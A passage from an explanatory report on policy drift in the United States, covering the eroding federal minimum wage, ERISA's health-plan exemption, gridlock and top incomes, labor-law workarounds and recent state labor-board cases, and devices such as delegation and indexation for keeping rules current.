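The model also assumes that the veto players stay the same, but elections eventually replace them, and a new right pivot may accept a change that the old one would have blocked. If the right pivot's ideal moved from 1 to 0.5, an outcome stuck at 0.8 would fall outside the gridlock interval, and the median could bring it back to 0.2. Brady and Volden argue that elections such as 1980's played a large part in releasing blocked policies. Callander and Martin think the shifts are usually too small to matter much, and they cite a finding that the interval never moved far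 enough during the twentieth century to free every policy position. The two views differ mainly over how often elections make a large difference. On either view, a correction that depends on an election may take years, and the error grows in the meantime.

Finally, drift in the model does not change who holds power. The three ideal points and the voting rule stay fixed, so a shock to 3 always brings the outcome back to the same median. Real drift shifts income, members and organization from some groups to others, and those groups help choose legislators. If a long period at 0.6 weakened the losing side enough to move the median from 0 to 0.4, the next crisis would bring the outcome back only to the new median of 0.4. Everyone in the chamber would regard the law as restored, but the original losers would have recovered only a third of what they lost.

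## What drift has done in the United States

To tell whether and how far a policy has drifted, researchers must link changes in records of prices, insurance coverage and incomes to a particular rule. The American evidence is strongest where the rule is a single number, such as the minimum wage. It is weaker for broader claims, and weakest for the claim that gridlock in Congress has raised the incomes of the richest Americans.

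### Evidence that a policy has drifted

To show drift, a researcher has to trace a changed effect to changed circumstances and rule out a change in the rule's text or official application. Showing that somebody used drift for political ends also requires evidence that an update was available and that opponents stopped it. Rocco and Thurston (2013) argued in *From metaphors to measures* that earlier work had given no clear observable signs to distinguish drift, conversion and layering, and they proposed indicators for each.

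The wording of the rule is one such sign. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) cites Rocco and Thurston's point that policies with "plainer, less malleable language" tend to change through drift. Officials cannot reinterpret a fixed dollar amount, so if its effect changes without an amendment, the cause must be outside the rule. If a mandate is vague, a researcher has to rule out conversion, because officials may have changed the mandate's meaning.

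The same article distinguishes interval freezing, in which a law fixes a number, from categorical freezing, in which it fixes a category of people or activities. The National Firearms Act of 1934 froze a number by putting a $200 tax on weapons such as machine guns and short-barreled shotguns. That was equal to more than $4,000 in today's money and too much for most buyers. In 2023 the tax was still $200 and had lost about 95 percent of its value. Laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting froze a category. As imprisonment grew, the number of people they barred rose from 1.17 million in 1976 to 6.1 million in 2016. This rise is harder to explain than the fall in the tax's value, which a price index can measure, because some states also changed their voting laws.

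Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, advise researchers to compare outcomes, follow what happens to reforms meant to correct drift, and consider the period they study. The federal limit on campaign contributions shows why the period matters. It stayed at $1,000 per candidate from 1976 to 2002 and lost more than two-thirds of its value before Congress tied it to inflation. A study ending in 2001 would describe a neglected rule and miss the later repair. Even a well-documented case may leave the cause of the change unclear. Béland and Powell warn that terms such as drift and layering often describe an episode of change without explaining it.

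### The federal minimum wage

Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low*, published in July 2026 by the progressive think tank CEPR, calls this the longest period without an increase since the minimum began in 1938. The law sets a specific dollar amount, and officials have no discretion over it. Prices rose 50.2 percent between January 2010 and January 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The federal minimum therefore buys what $4.83 bought in January 2010, a loss of one-third.

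The federal minimum wage had its greatest purchasing power in 1968. In *After the longest period in history without an increase, the federal minimum*, Zipperer calculated for the Economic Policy Institute that the current minimum is worth 41 percent less than the 1968 minimum, which was about $12.30 in January 2025 dollars. Zipperer used versions of the consumer price index that show less past inflation than the standard one. With the standard index, the loss would be about 50 percent.

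As a result, the federal minimum wage no longer lifts a single person out of official poverty. Someone who works 40 hours a week all year at $7.25 an hour earns $15,080. The government's poverty threshold reached $15,650 in 2025, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The minimum wage is now the lowest it's been in 70 years*.

The Cato Institute accepts that the federal minimum wage has lost value but denies that American workers face an eroding wage floor. States can set a higher minimum, and many let cities and counties go higher still. Cato averaged the highest minimum that applies in each place, weighted by the number of residents aged 16 to 64. This average rose from $7.45 in January 2010 to $12.13 in January 2026, an increase of 62.8 percent, or about 8 percent after inflation.

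Both findings are correct because they measure different things, and neither measures what people actually earn. The federal figure shows what happened to one statute that Congress left alone. Cato's figure is the average legal minimum where Americans live, regardless of whether they work or how much they earn. The Cato figure leaves out special rules for tipped workers, small employers and particular industries. The economist Ernie Tedeschi weighted places by the hours that minimum-wage workers put in and got a higher average legal minimum, because places with high minimums have more such workers.

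The minimum also varies widely around the national average. About 37.5 percent of working-age people live where it is still $7.25, so for the national average to be $12.13, the minimum for the other 62.5 percent must average about $15.06. If the population shares had been the same in 2010, the larger group's average minimum would have started at about $7.57 and risen by roughly a third in real terms, while the smaller group's fell by a third. California, New York, Washington state and the District of Columbia account for much of the gain. Without them, Cato's average is $10.85, almost exactly what $7.25 in January 2010 would be worth today.

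Twenty states, including most of the South, still have a minimum wage of $7.25, down from 36 in 2010. According to CEPR, 26 percent of workers in Mississippi and 17 percent in Texas earn less than $15 an hour. Only about 1 percent of American workers earned the federal minimum or less in 2024, partly because state laws require more and partly because employers pay more. Cato presents this as a reason not to worry about the federal minimum. But a long period of drift would also produce a low share, because a minimum that keeps losing value will eventually apply to almost nobody.

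Federal inaction has left a worker's legal minimum wage largely up to the state legislature, a change Congress never voted to make. In January 2010, the highest state minimum was $1.30 above the federal one. By January 2026, the gap was $9.88.

The evidence that the minimum wage has eroded is clearer than the evidence that opponents blocked an increase. Thirty-three senators, including Bernie Sanders, sponsored his 2025 bill to raise the minimum to $17 over five years. That is far short of a majority, and of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The sponsorship figures therefore don't show that a minority stopped a majority that wanted $17. Other senators may favor a smaller increase, however, and leaders often don't bring up a bill they expect to fall short of 60 votes, according to Equitable Growth's *The effects of the filibuster on U.S. economic policymaking*. The public is more united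 than Congress, with 86 percent of likely voters, including 84 percent of Republicans, saying in a poll reported by CEPR that $7.25 was not enough for basic necessities.

### The choice of baseline

The size of the minimum wage's decline depends on what one compares it to, and several comparisons are reasonable.

| Standard | Federal minimum that would meet it |
|---|---|
| One full-time worker reaches the 2025 poverty threshold | $7.52 |
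| Average real value since 1938 | $9.92 |
| Purchasing power in January 2010 | $10.89 |
| Purchasing power in 1968 | about $12.30 |
| Level that 62 percent of Americans supported in 2021 | $15.00 |

The two purchasing-power rows are in January 2026 and January 2025 dollars, but the difference is small. The $7.25 minimum wage is below every standard, by between 27 cents and $7.75.

The standards also measure different things. Purchasing power shows how much inflation has changed the policy since a chosen date, and the loss is large when measured from 1968, when purchasing power peaked. The opinion figure shows how far the law is from what people want now. That gap could grow because voters changed their minds while the policy's effects stayed the same, which would not be drift. A general aim, such as protecting low-paid workers, does not imply a dollar figure, although the original aim may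 seem the fairest standard.

*Litigating Policy Drift* concludes that no standard for updating a policy is neutral, because a rule that one side calls steadfast will seem outdated to the other. Liberals usually object when benefits lose value, while conservatives have objected to civil rights rules that kept judging particular places by their conditions in the 1960s. But researchers who specify an effect and a starting date can report a change without assuming that anyone should reverse it. The Cato Institute, which would prefer no minimum wage, can accept that the federal minimum has lost a third of its value since 2010 and still oppose restoring it.

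### The health clause in the 1974 pension law

Inflation would have eroded the value of the minimum wage whatever employers did, but the effects of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) changed because employers responded to the law.

Hacker recounts that before 1974, only the states regulated private health insurance. Most employers bought coverage from an insurer that served many workplaces, so premiums from one firm's healthy workers helped pay for sick workers at another. Some insurers had originally charged all subscribers nearly the same rate. ERISA dealt mainly with pensions, but the little-noticed clause described earlier exempted self-insured health plans from state regulation. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays workers' medical bills directly instead of buying a policy.

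The exemption gave large employers a new reason to leave the shared pools. By leaving, they could escape most state insurance rules and most lawsuits in state courts, and also stop subsidizing the care of other firms' workers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 workers at a large firm, whose care costs $2,000 each, and 1,000 workers at small firms, whose care costs $4,000 each. A single rate covering everyone's care would be $3,000. When the large firm starts paying its own bills, its cost falls to $2,000 per worker and the rate for the small firms rises to $4,000, even though nobody's health has changed and Congress has not amended the law.

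Small firms could not follow, because one serious illness can bankrupt a plan with twenty members. Insurers that had lost their large customers had more reason to avoid people with high expected costs. Hacker reports that people with chronic illnesses and people nearing old age found it increasingly hard to get coverage.

State governments might have responded by requiring employers to share these risks, but their rules did not apply to self-insured plans. This limit mattered more over time because the federal government was doing little to expand health coverage, which left the task to the states, and the exemption put a growing part of the market outside their control.

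By then, employers needed only to stop Congress from amending the clause, and one veto point was enough for that. Large employers had formed the ERISA Industry Committee in 1976, and it campaigned to keep the exemption. The employers had support from conservative politicians and from some unions that helped run self-insured plans. The subject was also so complicated that few voters followed it. Hacker found that government regulation of private health plans had changed relatively little since the mid-1970s, even though the plans had changed a great deal.

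In this case, Hacker can identify who benefited from the old text and how they defended it, which is only partly possible for the minimum wage. But he doesn't show how much coverage Americans lost because of the clause. Medical costs rose much faster than typical wages over the same decades, which would have led employers to cut back under almost any rule. His account also focuses on employers' choices and doesn't trace how judges interpreted the exemption. If court rulings extended its reach, part of the change was conversion rather than drift.

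Congress hardly discussed the clause, so its original aim is not much help as a baseline. Hacker uses the earlier practice of pooling risk across firms instead, and by that standard the change is large. Someone who asks only whether the clause still does what its text provides would find no change.

### Health coverage, pensions and unstable incomes

ERISA was one part of Hacker's broader argument that Americans had lost protection while most public programs survived. His most direct evidence is the decline in private health coverage, from more than 80 percent of Americans in the mid-1970s to less than 70 percent by the early 1990s. The share of workers insured through their own employer fell from 66 percent in 1979 to 54 percent in 1998. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42 percent to just over 26 percent. About 43 million people went without insurance for a whole year, and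 almost nine in ten of the uninsured lived in a family with at least one worker.

Throughout these decades the tax code subsidized workplace insurance, at a cost of more than $188 billion in 2004. The subsidy left employers free to decide what to offer, so they could drop coverage or charge workers more for it as costs rose.

The failure of President Bill Clinton's health reform plan in the early 1990s is good evidence of political conflict in this case. Policymakers had recognized the problem and had a detailed alternative. The White House described the growing number of uninsured people as a reversal of progress made between the 1940s and the 1970s. The conservative activist William Kristol warned that a successful plan would help Democrats win back middle-class voters. But Hacker writes that many Americans feared for the private insurance they already had, so the defeat does not show that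 a small minority blocked what a settled majority wanted.

Public programs made up for some of the loss. Congress extended Medicaid, the health program for poor people, in the 1980s and created a health program for children in 1997. Medicare, the program for older people, kept its basic design, but its beneficiaries spent a larger share of their income on medical care than when it began. Medicare did not cover most prescription drugs until Congress added a benefit in 2003, which Hacker expected to pay for only a small share of drug costs. *Policy drift and its reversal* uses this episode to study why people who had favored drift later decided to reverse it.

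The most important correction to Hacker's 2004 article came in 2010, when Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Hacker had thought that the expansion of public coverage had probably ended, but the act changed Medicaid from a program for certain categories of poor people into what Scheffler (2024), in *The Ghosts of the Affordable Care Act*, calls a near-universal entitlement for Americans with low incomes. The Supreme Court later allowed states to refuse the Medicaid expansion, and some did. Hacker's figures through 1998 still show a real loss of coverage, but they don't show that the loss was permanent.

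Pensions fit the idea of drift less well because the rules themselves changed. Employers moved from traditional plans, which promise a set income in retirement, to accounts such as the 401(k), in which workers bear the investment risk. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the value of pension benefits for current workers fell in every income group, and fastest for the lowest paid. Congress added the 401(k) provision to the tax code in 1978, and in 1981 the tax agency ruled that workers could use it to set aside their own wages. Congress later expanded the tax advantages of such accounts. Hacker classifies most of this change as conversion and layering, because officials reinterpreted one rule and legislators added others.

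A smaller part of the change in pensions does count as drift. ERISA created a public insurer to protect traditional pensions when a company's plan failed. The insurer's guarantee covers fewer workers' retirement savings as employers switch to individual accounts, even if its terms stay the same.

Hacker and Nigar Nargis measured how much American families' incomes varied over time, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same families over many years. They adjusted for family size and for the general rise in incomes. The variance more than doubled between 1974 and 1998. At its peak in the mid-1990s, family income was about five times as unstable as in the early 1970s, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the years compared.

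Later tests did not confirm a continuing surge. The Congressional Budget Office, which had access to Social Security earnings records, reported in 2007 and 2008 that the variability of earnings and household incomes had changed little since the 1980s. These records avoid some of the errors people make when reporting their income in surveys. The comparison begins too late to rule out an increase during the 1970s, but it gives good reason to doubt the mid-1990s peak, and the fivefold figure is not reliable evidence of how much risk families had taken on.

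Even an accurate measure of income instability would not by itself show drift. A family's income may fall because a parent loses a job or chooses to work less, and public programs were meant to cover only some of these risks. A closer test would be to follow people who lost their jobs and measure how much of their lost pay unemployment insurance replaced. This would also capture the effect of eligibility rules that have not changed to include independent contractors, who by some recent estimates make up as much as 15 percent of workers.

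Hacker also compared the United States with other rich countries, which faced some of the same economic pressures. Across 12 other countries, taxes and transfers reduced inequality by about 10 percent more at the end of the period he examined than at the start. In the United States, they reduced it slightly less in 1997 than in 1986. This makes it harder to blame the American result entirely on worldwide economic change. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because Congress also passed new laws in those years, including the 1996 overhaul of cash welfare.

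### Gridlock and the top 1 percent

Political scientists have also tried to measure how gridlock affects inequality as a whole. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2014) studied the share of American income that went to the richest 1 percent of earners from 1940 to 2006. They counted market income, such as pay and profits, before taxes and government benefits. They reasoned that if conditions were pushing top incomes up, a Congress that could not act would let the increase continue.

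They used two measures of how hard it was for Congress to act. The first was the ideological distance between the median senator and the senator whose vote ends a filibuster, which is half the width of a gridlock interval in a simple case. The second was the amount of legislation Congress passed, with more weight on important laws. They also controlled for changes in top tax rates, financial deregulation and interest rates.

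The top share tended to be larger when the distance to the filibuster pivot was greater and when Congress passed less legislation. The association was stronger when the top share was already high. Other measures of political polarization did not show a similar effect. In *How Institutional Gridlock in U.S. Politics Benefits the Rich*, Kelly reports that an increase in distance equal to the gap between Republican senators John McCain and Richard Lugar was associated with a rise of nearly four percentage points in the top share. A Congress that passed relatively few laws was associated with a rise of six points, compared with an average Congress.

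These are very large effects. The top share grew from just under 9 percent in the mid-1970s to 22.5 percent in 2012, an increase of about 13.5 points, so six points would be more than two-fifths of it. Part of the explanation is that the statistical model lets effects build up. In the main version that Kelly, in *Status Quo Bias Models*, later reported, the relevant terms are approximately

change in top share = −0.18 × last year's top share − 0.04 × last year's legislation + other terms.

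At an average level of inequality, a 10-point fall in the legislation index adds 0.4 points to the top share the next year. If legislation stays at the lower level, the top share keeps rising until the pull of the first term offsets the yearly addition, after a total rise of 0.4 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.2 points. The long-run estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the effects of a slow Congress persist and accumulate at the same rate across seven decades.

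Inaction could have raised top incomes in finance, but some of the increase came from laws that Congress passed. Equitable Growth describes a period in which banking rules from the 1930s stayed in place while finance became global, leaving gaps that firms could exploit. Congress also passed laws to deregulate finance, and in the late 1990s it repealed the required separation of commercial and investment banking. In the original study, deregulation and cuts in top tax rates were also associated with a larger top income share.

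The evidence that gridlock itself has an effect has several weaknesses. Kelly has only 67 annual observations, and one of the later versions of the model uses about twenty predictors. That version adds controls for tax, deregulation and interest rates, and its estimate for the previous year's filibuster distance is 6.18 with a standard error of 4.80, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for legislation is more robust, although it falls by half when Kelly instead controls for which party held each chamber.

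The historical record also varies more than the averages suggest. Segelken (2013), in *Super rich benefit from 'status quo bias'*, notes that the top share and the filibuster distance moved differently from 1958 to 1976. Senators seldom filibustered ordinary bills for much of that time, so the distance may not have measured a real obstacle. One of the two peaks in legislation came in the late 1980s, when top incomes were already growing quickly.

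In theory, drift should matter most when conditions are changing fast, but the study tested whether the effect grew when the top share was high. In the early 1940s the share was high but falling. If outside conditions were driving that fall, a legislature that did nothing would have let inequality shrink.

Inequality may also cause inaction. Rich people can use their money to support candidates who block legislation, and inequality may push the parties further apart. In *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026), Kelly and Jana Morgan find that inaction and inequality reinforce each other, but they say that this does not prove causality. Their simplest comparison, over nearly a century, gives a correlation of 0.61 between inaction and the top share. Two series that both fall until the 1970s and then rise will have a high correlation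 even if neither affects the other. Declining unions, foreign competition and higher pay for educated workers followed much the same timetable.

Evidence about particular bills would connect gridlock to inequality more directly. According to Equitable Growth, Emily DiVito of the Roosevelt Institute examined 49 bills since 1947 on workers' power or corporate influence that won at least 50 votes in the Senate but not the 60 needed to proceed. She judged that nine of them would probably have become law without the filibuster, and that eight of those would have expanded workers' rights or limited corporate power. This fits the argument that gridlock helps the rich, but nine bills in more than seventy years seem too few to explain an effect of several percentage points, unless much of the blocking kept bills from ever reaching the floor.

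## How people who lose from drift respond

In the formal models, the same median and pivots face every shock, but real policies also affect who takes part in later political conflicts. Social Security gave older Americans a benefit to defend, and federal labor law gave unions a protected way to gain members. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a policy's effect on later politics through the groups and interests it creates or weakens. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift also has feedback effects. They focus on the people drift harms because earlier research had mostly studied those who gain from it and block updates.

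### Pressure to act, with limits on what can be done

Galvin and Hacker start from the fact that a drifting rule stays in force. Its supporters could once protect it by blocking hostile bills. Now their opponents benefit from blocking bills, and the supporters need a winning coalition to pass one. If they can't get one in Congress, they may turn to state legislatures, courts or agencies, where they can build something new alongside the old rule. But they can build only what the old rule permits, so they usually end up with a second-best solution that creates new problems.

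As a rule's effects change, the groups that grew up around it lose the money, members and public sympathy it used to bring them. They have to find other income, recruit differently or make new allies, and some fail.

Drift also creates problems that existing groups may be unable or unwilling to take on, which leaves room for new groups. New groups need money and supporters that the existing ones have not already claimed, and they find both among the people the policy serves worst.

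Old and new reform groups often clash. An old group usually has something left to protect, while a new group's members may get nothing from the existing arrangement and want to replace it. The two may also compete for the same donations. Division hurts reformers more than their opponents, who may be able to keep a rule unchanged even when they are divided.

Because drift is slow and hard to see, all these responses tend to come late. By the time people recognize the problem, those who benefit from it may have become powerful enough to block the simplest remedies. Voters seldom lead the response, because they would have to believe that a new law would have prevented a hardship before they blamed inaction for it, and activists find it hard to convince them of that.

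The winners have no reason to relent merely because the losers are suffering, since they often gain what the losers lose. But they may reconsider if the losers' response threatens them, for example if a more radical reform gains support or they have to deal with a complicated mix of state laws. In gridlock models, drift can move the status quo far enough that the same legislators will agree to change it. Galvin and Hacker add that large reforms usually require new legislators as well.

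### Cases that differ in direction and outcome

Galvin and Hacker test these expectations on four American policies. Drift is contractionary if a policy comes to cover or give less, and expansionary if it comes to cover or give more. For each kind of drift, they chose one policy that Congress eventually overhauled and one that it did not. If the same responses appeared in all four cases, neither the direction of drift nor the eventual outcome could explain them.

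| | Contractionary drift | Expansionary drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Major revision** | Health care: stalemate from 1965, overhaul in 2010 | Cash welfare: created in 1935, replaced in 1996 |
| **No major revision** | Labor law: enacted in 1935, last amended in 1959 | Disability insurance: enacted in 1956 |

In health care, the main older groups were industrial unions. They had won good workplace insurance for their members and mostly wanted to shore up that system, even as it covered fewer people. Unions of service workers, whose jobs were less stable, saw little benefit in it. Newer groups of doctors, nurses and online activists wanted tax-funded insurance for everyone. After Barack Obama's election in 2008, most of these groups worked together. They all wanted more people to have coverage, and the old system had shrunk so far that the industrial unions had less to lose.

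The industries that had resisted reform changed their positions even more. Insurers were losing customers as small employers dropped coverage and large ones used the ERISA exemption to insure themselves. Hospitals were treating more patients who could not pay. The industries also feared that Congress might create a government insurer to compete with or replace them. Drift had begun to hurt groups that could block a bill, which made the problem resemble policy decay. These groups bargained over the terms of reform. The Affordable Care Act left workplace insurance in place and did not create a government competitor. It required individuals to have insurance, as Massachusetts already did. Reformers there had chosen that design partly because federal law probably prevented the state from placing the requirement on employers.

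Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash welfare program, began as modest help for single mothers. The number of families receiving it more than tripled between 1962 and 1982, and by 1995 it was five times the 1962 level. Unskilled work was disappearing from northern cities just as many Black southerners moved there, more children were born outside marriage, and activists had reduced the stigma of claiming benefits. Democrats controlled the House from 1955 to 1995 and could prevent deep cuts. Critics also faced what the political scientist Kent Weaver called the "dual clientele trap," in which penalties for parents who did not work were popular but harmed children.

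Reformers could not change the federal law, so they turned to the states. By President Clinton's first term, 43 states had federal permission to depart from the program's rules. Wisconsin replaced the program with time-limited aid tied to work, and such experiments became models for the 1996 law. Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, helped bring religious conservatives into the campaign by arguing that welfare harmed children by weakening the family. The program's defenders fared worse. The National Welfare Rights Organization, founded in 1966, split over strategy and went bankrupt in 1975. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, and the 1996 law ended the program.

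The share of adults receiving federal disability insurance, which pays workers who can no longer work, grew from 0.18 percent in 1957 to 4.7 percent in 2016. Part of this growth was drift, because more women had worked long enough to qualify, the workforce had aged, and men with little education had fewer jobs to turn to. Another part came from formal revision and conversion. A 1984 law required the agency to write new standards for judging disability, and officials then gave more weight to pain and to how well applicants could function. By the mid-2000s, people with mental or musculoskeletal conditions made up more than half of beneficiaries.

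The theory's account of old groups also fits this case poorly. The program's original backers did not have to adapt or decline, because groups that supported it multiplied as it expanded. The costs fell on workers who pay payroll tax, a scattered and unorganized group. The business groups that had once opposed the program mostly stopped opposing it. The new groups were disability rights advocates, from both left and right, who wanted to help disabled people work. They left the insurance program alone and won a separate law, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bans discrimination and gives disabled workers a right to reasonable adjustments.

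A person qualifies for Social Security disability insurance by being unable to work, but claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 by arguing that he could work if the employer made adjustments. Employers' lawyers have used an accepted insurance claim as evidence against former employees who wanted their jobs back. The Supreme Court took up this conflict in 1999 but left trial judges to settle it case by case. The financial pressure to overhaul the insurance program has also eased. In 2019 its trustees projected that it could pay full benefits until 2052, twenty years longer than they had projected a year earlier.

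### A labor law written for the 1930s

Labor law shows workarounds most clearly, because Congress has never reduced the need for them. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to form a union and required employers to bargain with it. Workers organize one employer at a time, and a union that wins a majority in a workplace unit represents everyone in that unit. This system suits a factory with a stable workforce better than a restaurant chain or a temp agency. The act doesn't cover farmworkers, domestic workers or independent contractors, and an employer who interferes in a union election faces negligible penalties.

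Unions tried and failed to update the act in 1978, the early 1990s and 2009. Filibusters blocked bills in 1992 and 1994 that had majority support in both houses of Congress. This is stronger evidence of blocking than the record on the federal minimum wage, and the case meets even Hacker and Pierson's narrow definition of drift.

About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1940s. By 2025 only 5.9 percent did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* puts the share at 6.8 percent when it includes nonmembers covered by a union contract. Galvin and Hacker call this collapse the most visible consequence of drift, but they don't estimate how much of it a modernized law would have prevented. In the public sector, which the 1935 act does not cover, 32.9 percent of workers were union members in 2025.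 That gap is consistent with their argument, but governments, unlike private employers, also face little competition and can't move abroad. Some of the decline also came from court and labor board rulings that strengthened employers' position, which count as conversion rather than drift.

The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, adapted by building Working America, an affiliate whose more than three million members pay no dues and campaign for the federation's political goals. The Service Employees International Union also adapted, paying for the Fight for $15, a wage campaign that mobilized mostly nonunion workers.

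New organizations also formed, especially after millions of immigrants entered low-wage work in the 1990s. Many were worker centers, local groups that help people recover unpaid wages and learn their rights. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, the reporter Josh Eidelson coined the name "alt-labor" for these groups in 2013. They are nonprofits and don't claim to represent anyone in bargaining. They pressure employers with protests, boycotts and bad publicity, and lobby states and cities for employment laws.

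Employment laws give each worker rights, such as a minimum wage or protection from discrimination, that do not depend on a union. States have steadily passed more of these laws since the 1960s. Most workers' remaining workplace protections now come from them rather than from collective bargaining, according to Broadstreet's *Union Contributions to the Historic Shift in Workplace Governance*. Unions helped pass many of the laws even as their membership shrank.

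### What the substitutes could not do

States wrote employment laws partly because federal law kept them from rewriting labor law. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in *Garmon* that states may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 arguably covers. In 1976 it barred them from regulating matters that Congress had meant to leave to market forces. A state that wants stronger bargaining rights can therefore grant them only to workers outside the act, such as farmworkers or its own employees. The courts are partly responsible for how little room the act leaves states, because its text does not spell out these limits.

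Employment law also lacks much of what a union provides. A state can require a restaurant to pay $15 an hour, but that gives the cooks no way to negotiate over schedules or bargain for $17. A worker whose employer ignores the law has to know her rights and find the time and money to pursue them. The law also doesn't create a dues-paying membership that can defend it politically. In *The New Labor Law*, Andrias concludes that employment law has not made up for the decline of unions.

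Unions and state employment laws can also undermine each other. Some union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, which can leave members without the protection of state law. Some economists argue that workers have less reason to join a union when the state gives them for free part of what a union would win. Unions and newer groups such as worker centers also compete for money. After state laws and Supreme Court rulings let workers stop paying fees to unions they had not joined, unions had less to spend on campaigns such as the Fight for $15. Worker centers, which depend heavily on foundation grants, then faced more competition for them. Galvin finds in *From Labor Law to Employment Law* that the new laws and groups gave workers real rights but added new problems without solving the old ones.

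New York recently tested how much room the 1935 act leaves states. In 2025 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, had too few members to decide cases. New York passed a law letting its own board hear private-sector disputes unless the federal board had "successfully asserted" jurisdiction (Eron and Gruttadaurio, 2026, *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State’s Effort to Replace the NLRB*). Amazon sued, and a federal judge struck the law down in July 2026.

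In *Amazon.com Services LLC v. New York State Public Employment Relations Board*, New York and a union argued that there was no longer a reason to give the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) sole authority, because the board had lost its independence and could not function. Judge Komitee replied that *Garmon* bound him and that changed circumstances were a matter for Congress. He quoted a recent opinion by two Supreme Court justices: "Statutes change only when Congress changes them." According to the NLRB, New York has accepted the judgment as binding.

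In December 2025 another federal judge blocked most of a similar California law while the case continues. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Wins Court Order Blocking California’s New Labor Board Law* reports that he acknowledged "significant" harm to workers who could not assert their rights, but thought the risk of conflicting authority outweighed it. California may still act in a few situations, such as when the federal act no longer covers a worker, according to CalChamber's *Federal Court Largely Suspends California’s New Labor Law*. The federal board regained enough members to function the same month. Its paralysis was sudden rather than gradual like drift, but the legal barrier to state laws like this one is the same one reformers have faced since 1959.

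Congress has come closer to acting. After workers vote for a union, they wait an average of 465 days for a first contract, according to NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026). The Faster Labor Contracts Act would bring in federal mediators after 90 days without a deal and then, if necessary, an arbitrator to settle the terms. House leaders did not bring the bill to a vote, so its supporters forced one with a discharge petition, which requires the support of a majority of members. The House passed the bill on June 9, 2026, by 230 to 193, with 20 Republicans in favor. It was still pending in the Senate in late July, according to Vafai's *Employers Stall Labor Contracts for Years. A New Bill Could Change That* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expected resistance there and a possible presidential veto. Galvin and Hacker had predicted that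 labor law would keep drifting until a more left-wing Democratic Party won a large majority. The Republican votes suggest that a narrower coalition could pass a limited fix, at least in the House.

### Whether drift brings about its own correction

Two of the four cases ended in major legislation, but they offer little evidence that drift eventually provokes a correction for the many rules whose effects shift modestly or whose losers never find one another. Galvin and Hacker chose policies that had drifted far and that scholars could follow over a long period, and large harms give people more reason to organize. In a 2019 draft, they presented the cases only as a demanding check on whether their argument was plausible.

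Another, milder example comes from Chloe Thurston's research on housing. Mortgage lenders treated women as poor credit risks, and federal rules supported the practice. By the 1960s and 1970s more women had steady jobs, and evidence was growing that they were less of a risk than men. Feminist groups that had not worked on housing before filed lawsuits and lobbied regulators and legislators, and in 1974 Congress banned sex discrimination in lending. The drift was smaller and the correction came sooner, but this is again a case in which the losers organized and won.

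None of the cases shows how people respond when efforts to change a rule are blocked but its effects stay the same. Advocates who lose in Congress often turn to the states even without drift, so gridlock alone may account for some of the behavior that Galvin and Hacker attribute to drift. They claim only that drift shapes these responses, not that it causes them by itself. The best evidence for that claim is the form the responses took. Massachusetts put the duty to insure on individuals, and states passed wage laws instead of bargaining laws, because in each case an old federal statute stood in the way of the alternative.

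With only one case for each combination, the comparison can't establish why some policies are revised and others are not. But the contrast between health care and labor law suggests that revision may depend less on how much the losers suffer than on whether drift comes to hurt groups with the power to block reform. Drift in health care eventually hurt insurers and hospitals, which had that power. Drift in labor law has hurt employers very little, and they still oppose most changes.

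Even successful corrections were slow. The Affordable Care Act came 45 years after Medicare, and the 1996 welfare law came 34 years after 1962, when welfare caseloads were still small. Neither law compensated people for the intervening years. The welfare law ended the program rather than restoring its original purpose, and it left many poor mothers with new difficulties, such as paying for child care while they worked.

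The losers also kept the means to respond. Unions lost most of their share of the private workforce but still had 7.4 million members there in 2025, enough to pay for campaigns and win votes in the House. People without health insurance could vote, and they had allies in unions and advocacy groups. Losers may not keep these resources under every kind of drift. As imprisonment grew, for example, felony voting bans took the vote away from more of the people they harmed. Welfare recipients kept the vote but lost their main national organization 21 years before Congress replaced their program, and the new law followed the designs of the program's critics more closely than those of its defenders. Advanced AI could also put such resources at risk.

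## Keeping a rule current without passing a new law

Reformers in health care, welfare and labor law tried to correct an old statute by passing a new one, and those who succeeded waited decades. A legislature can shorten that wait by deciding, when it first writes a rule, how the rule will change later. It can give an agency power to adjust the policy, tie a figure to an index, use broad words that courts will apply to new facts, or set a date on which the law expires. Renewing an expiring law still takes a vote, but if the vote fails, the law lapses instead of continuing unchanged.

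| Device | What triggers an update | Who controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An agency decides that conditions have changed | Agency heads, and whoever can remove or overrule them | The agency has aims of its own, or a court denies that it has the power |
| Indexation | A published statistic moves | The legislators who chose the formula | The formula tracks the wrong thing |
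| Broad standard | Somebody sues | Judges, one case at a time | The ruling comes after the harm |
| Sunset clause | A date arrives | Whoever writes the renewal bill, and whoever can block it | The law lapses although most legislators wanted it |

### Letting an agency make the adjustment

A legislature delegates when it gives an agency the power to set or adjust policy within limits. Callander and Krehbiel argue that legislators who disagree about policy can still agree to delegate because they all dislike uncertainty about which outcome they will get.

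Suppose the law now produces an outcome of 0 in the legislature with ideal points at −1, 0 and 1. Next period, a shock will move the outcome to 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. If the policy stays fixed, each pivot expects a loss of 1.25 and the median expects a loss of 0.25, again measured by squared distance. If the legislators instead give full control to a centrist agency whose ideal outcome is 0, the agency offsets either shock and keeps the outcome at 0. The loss is then 1 for each pivot and 0 for the median, so all three gain 0.25, which is the square of the shock.

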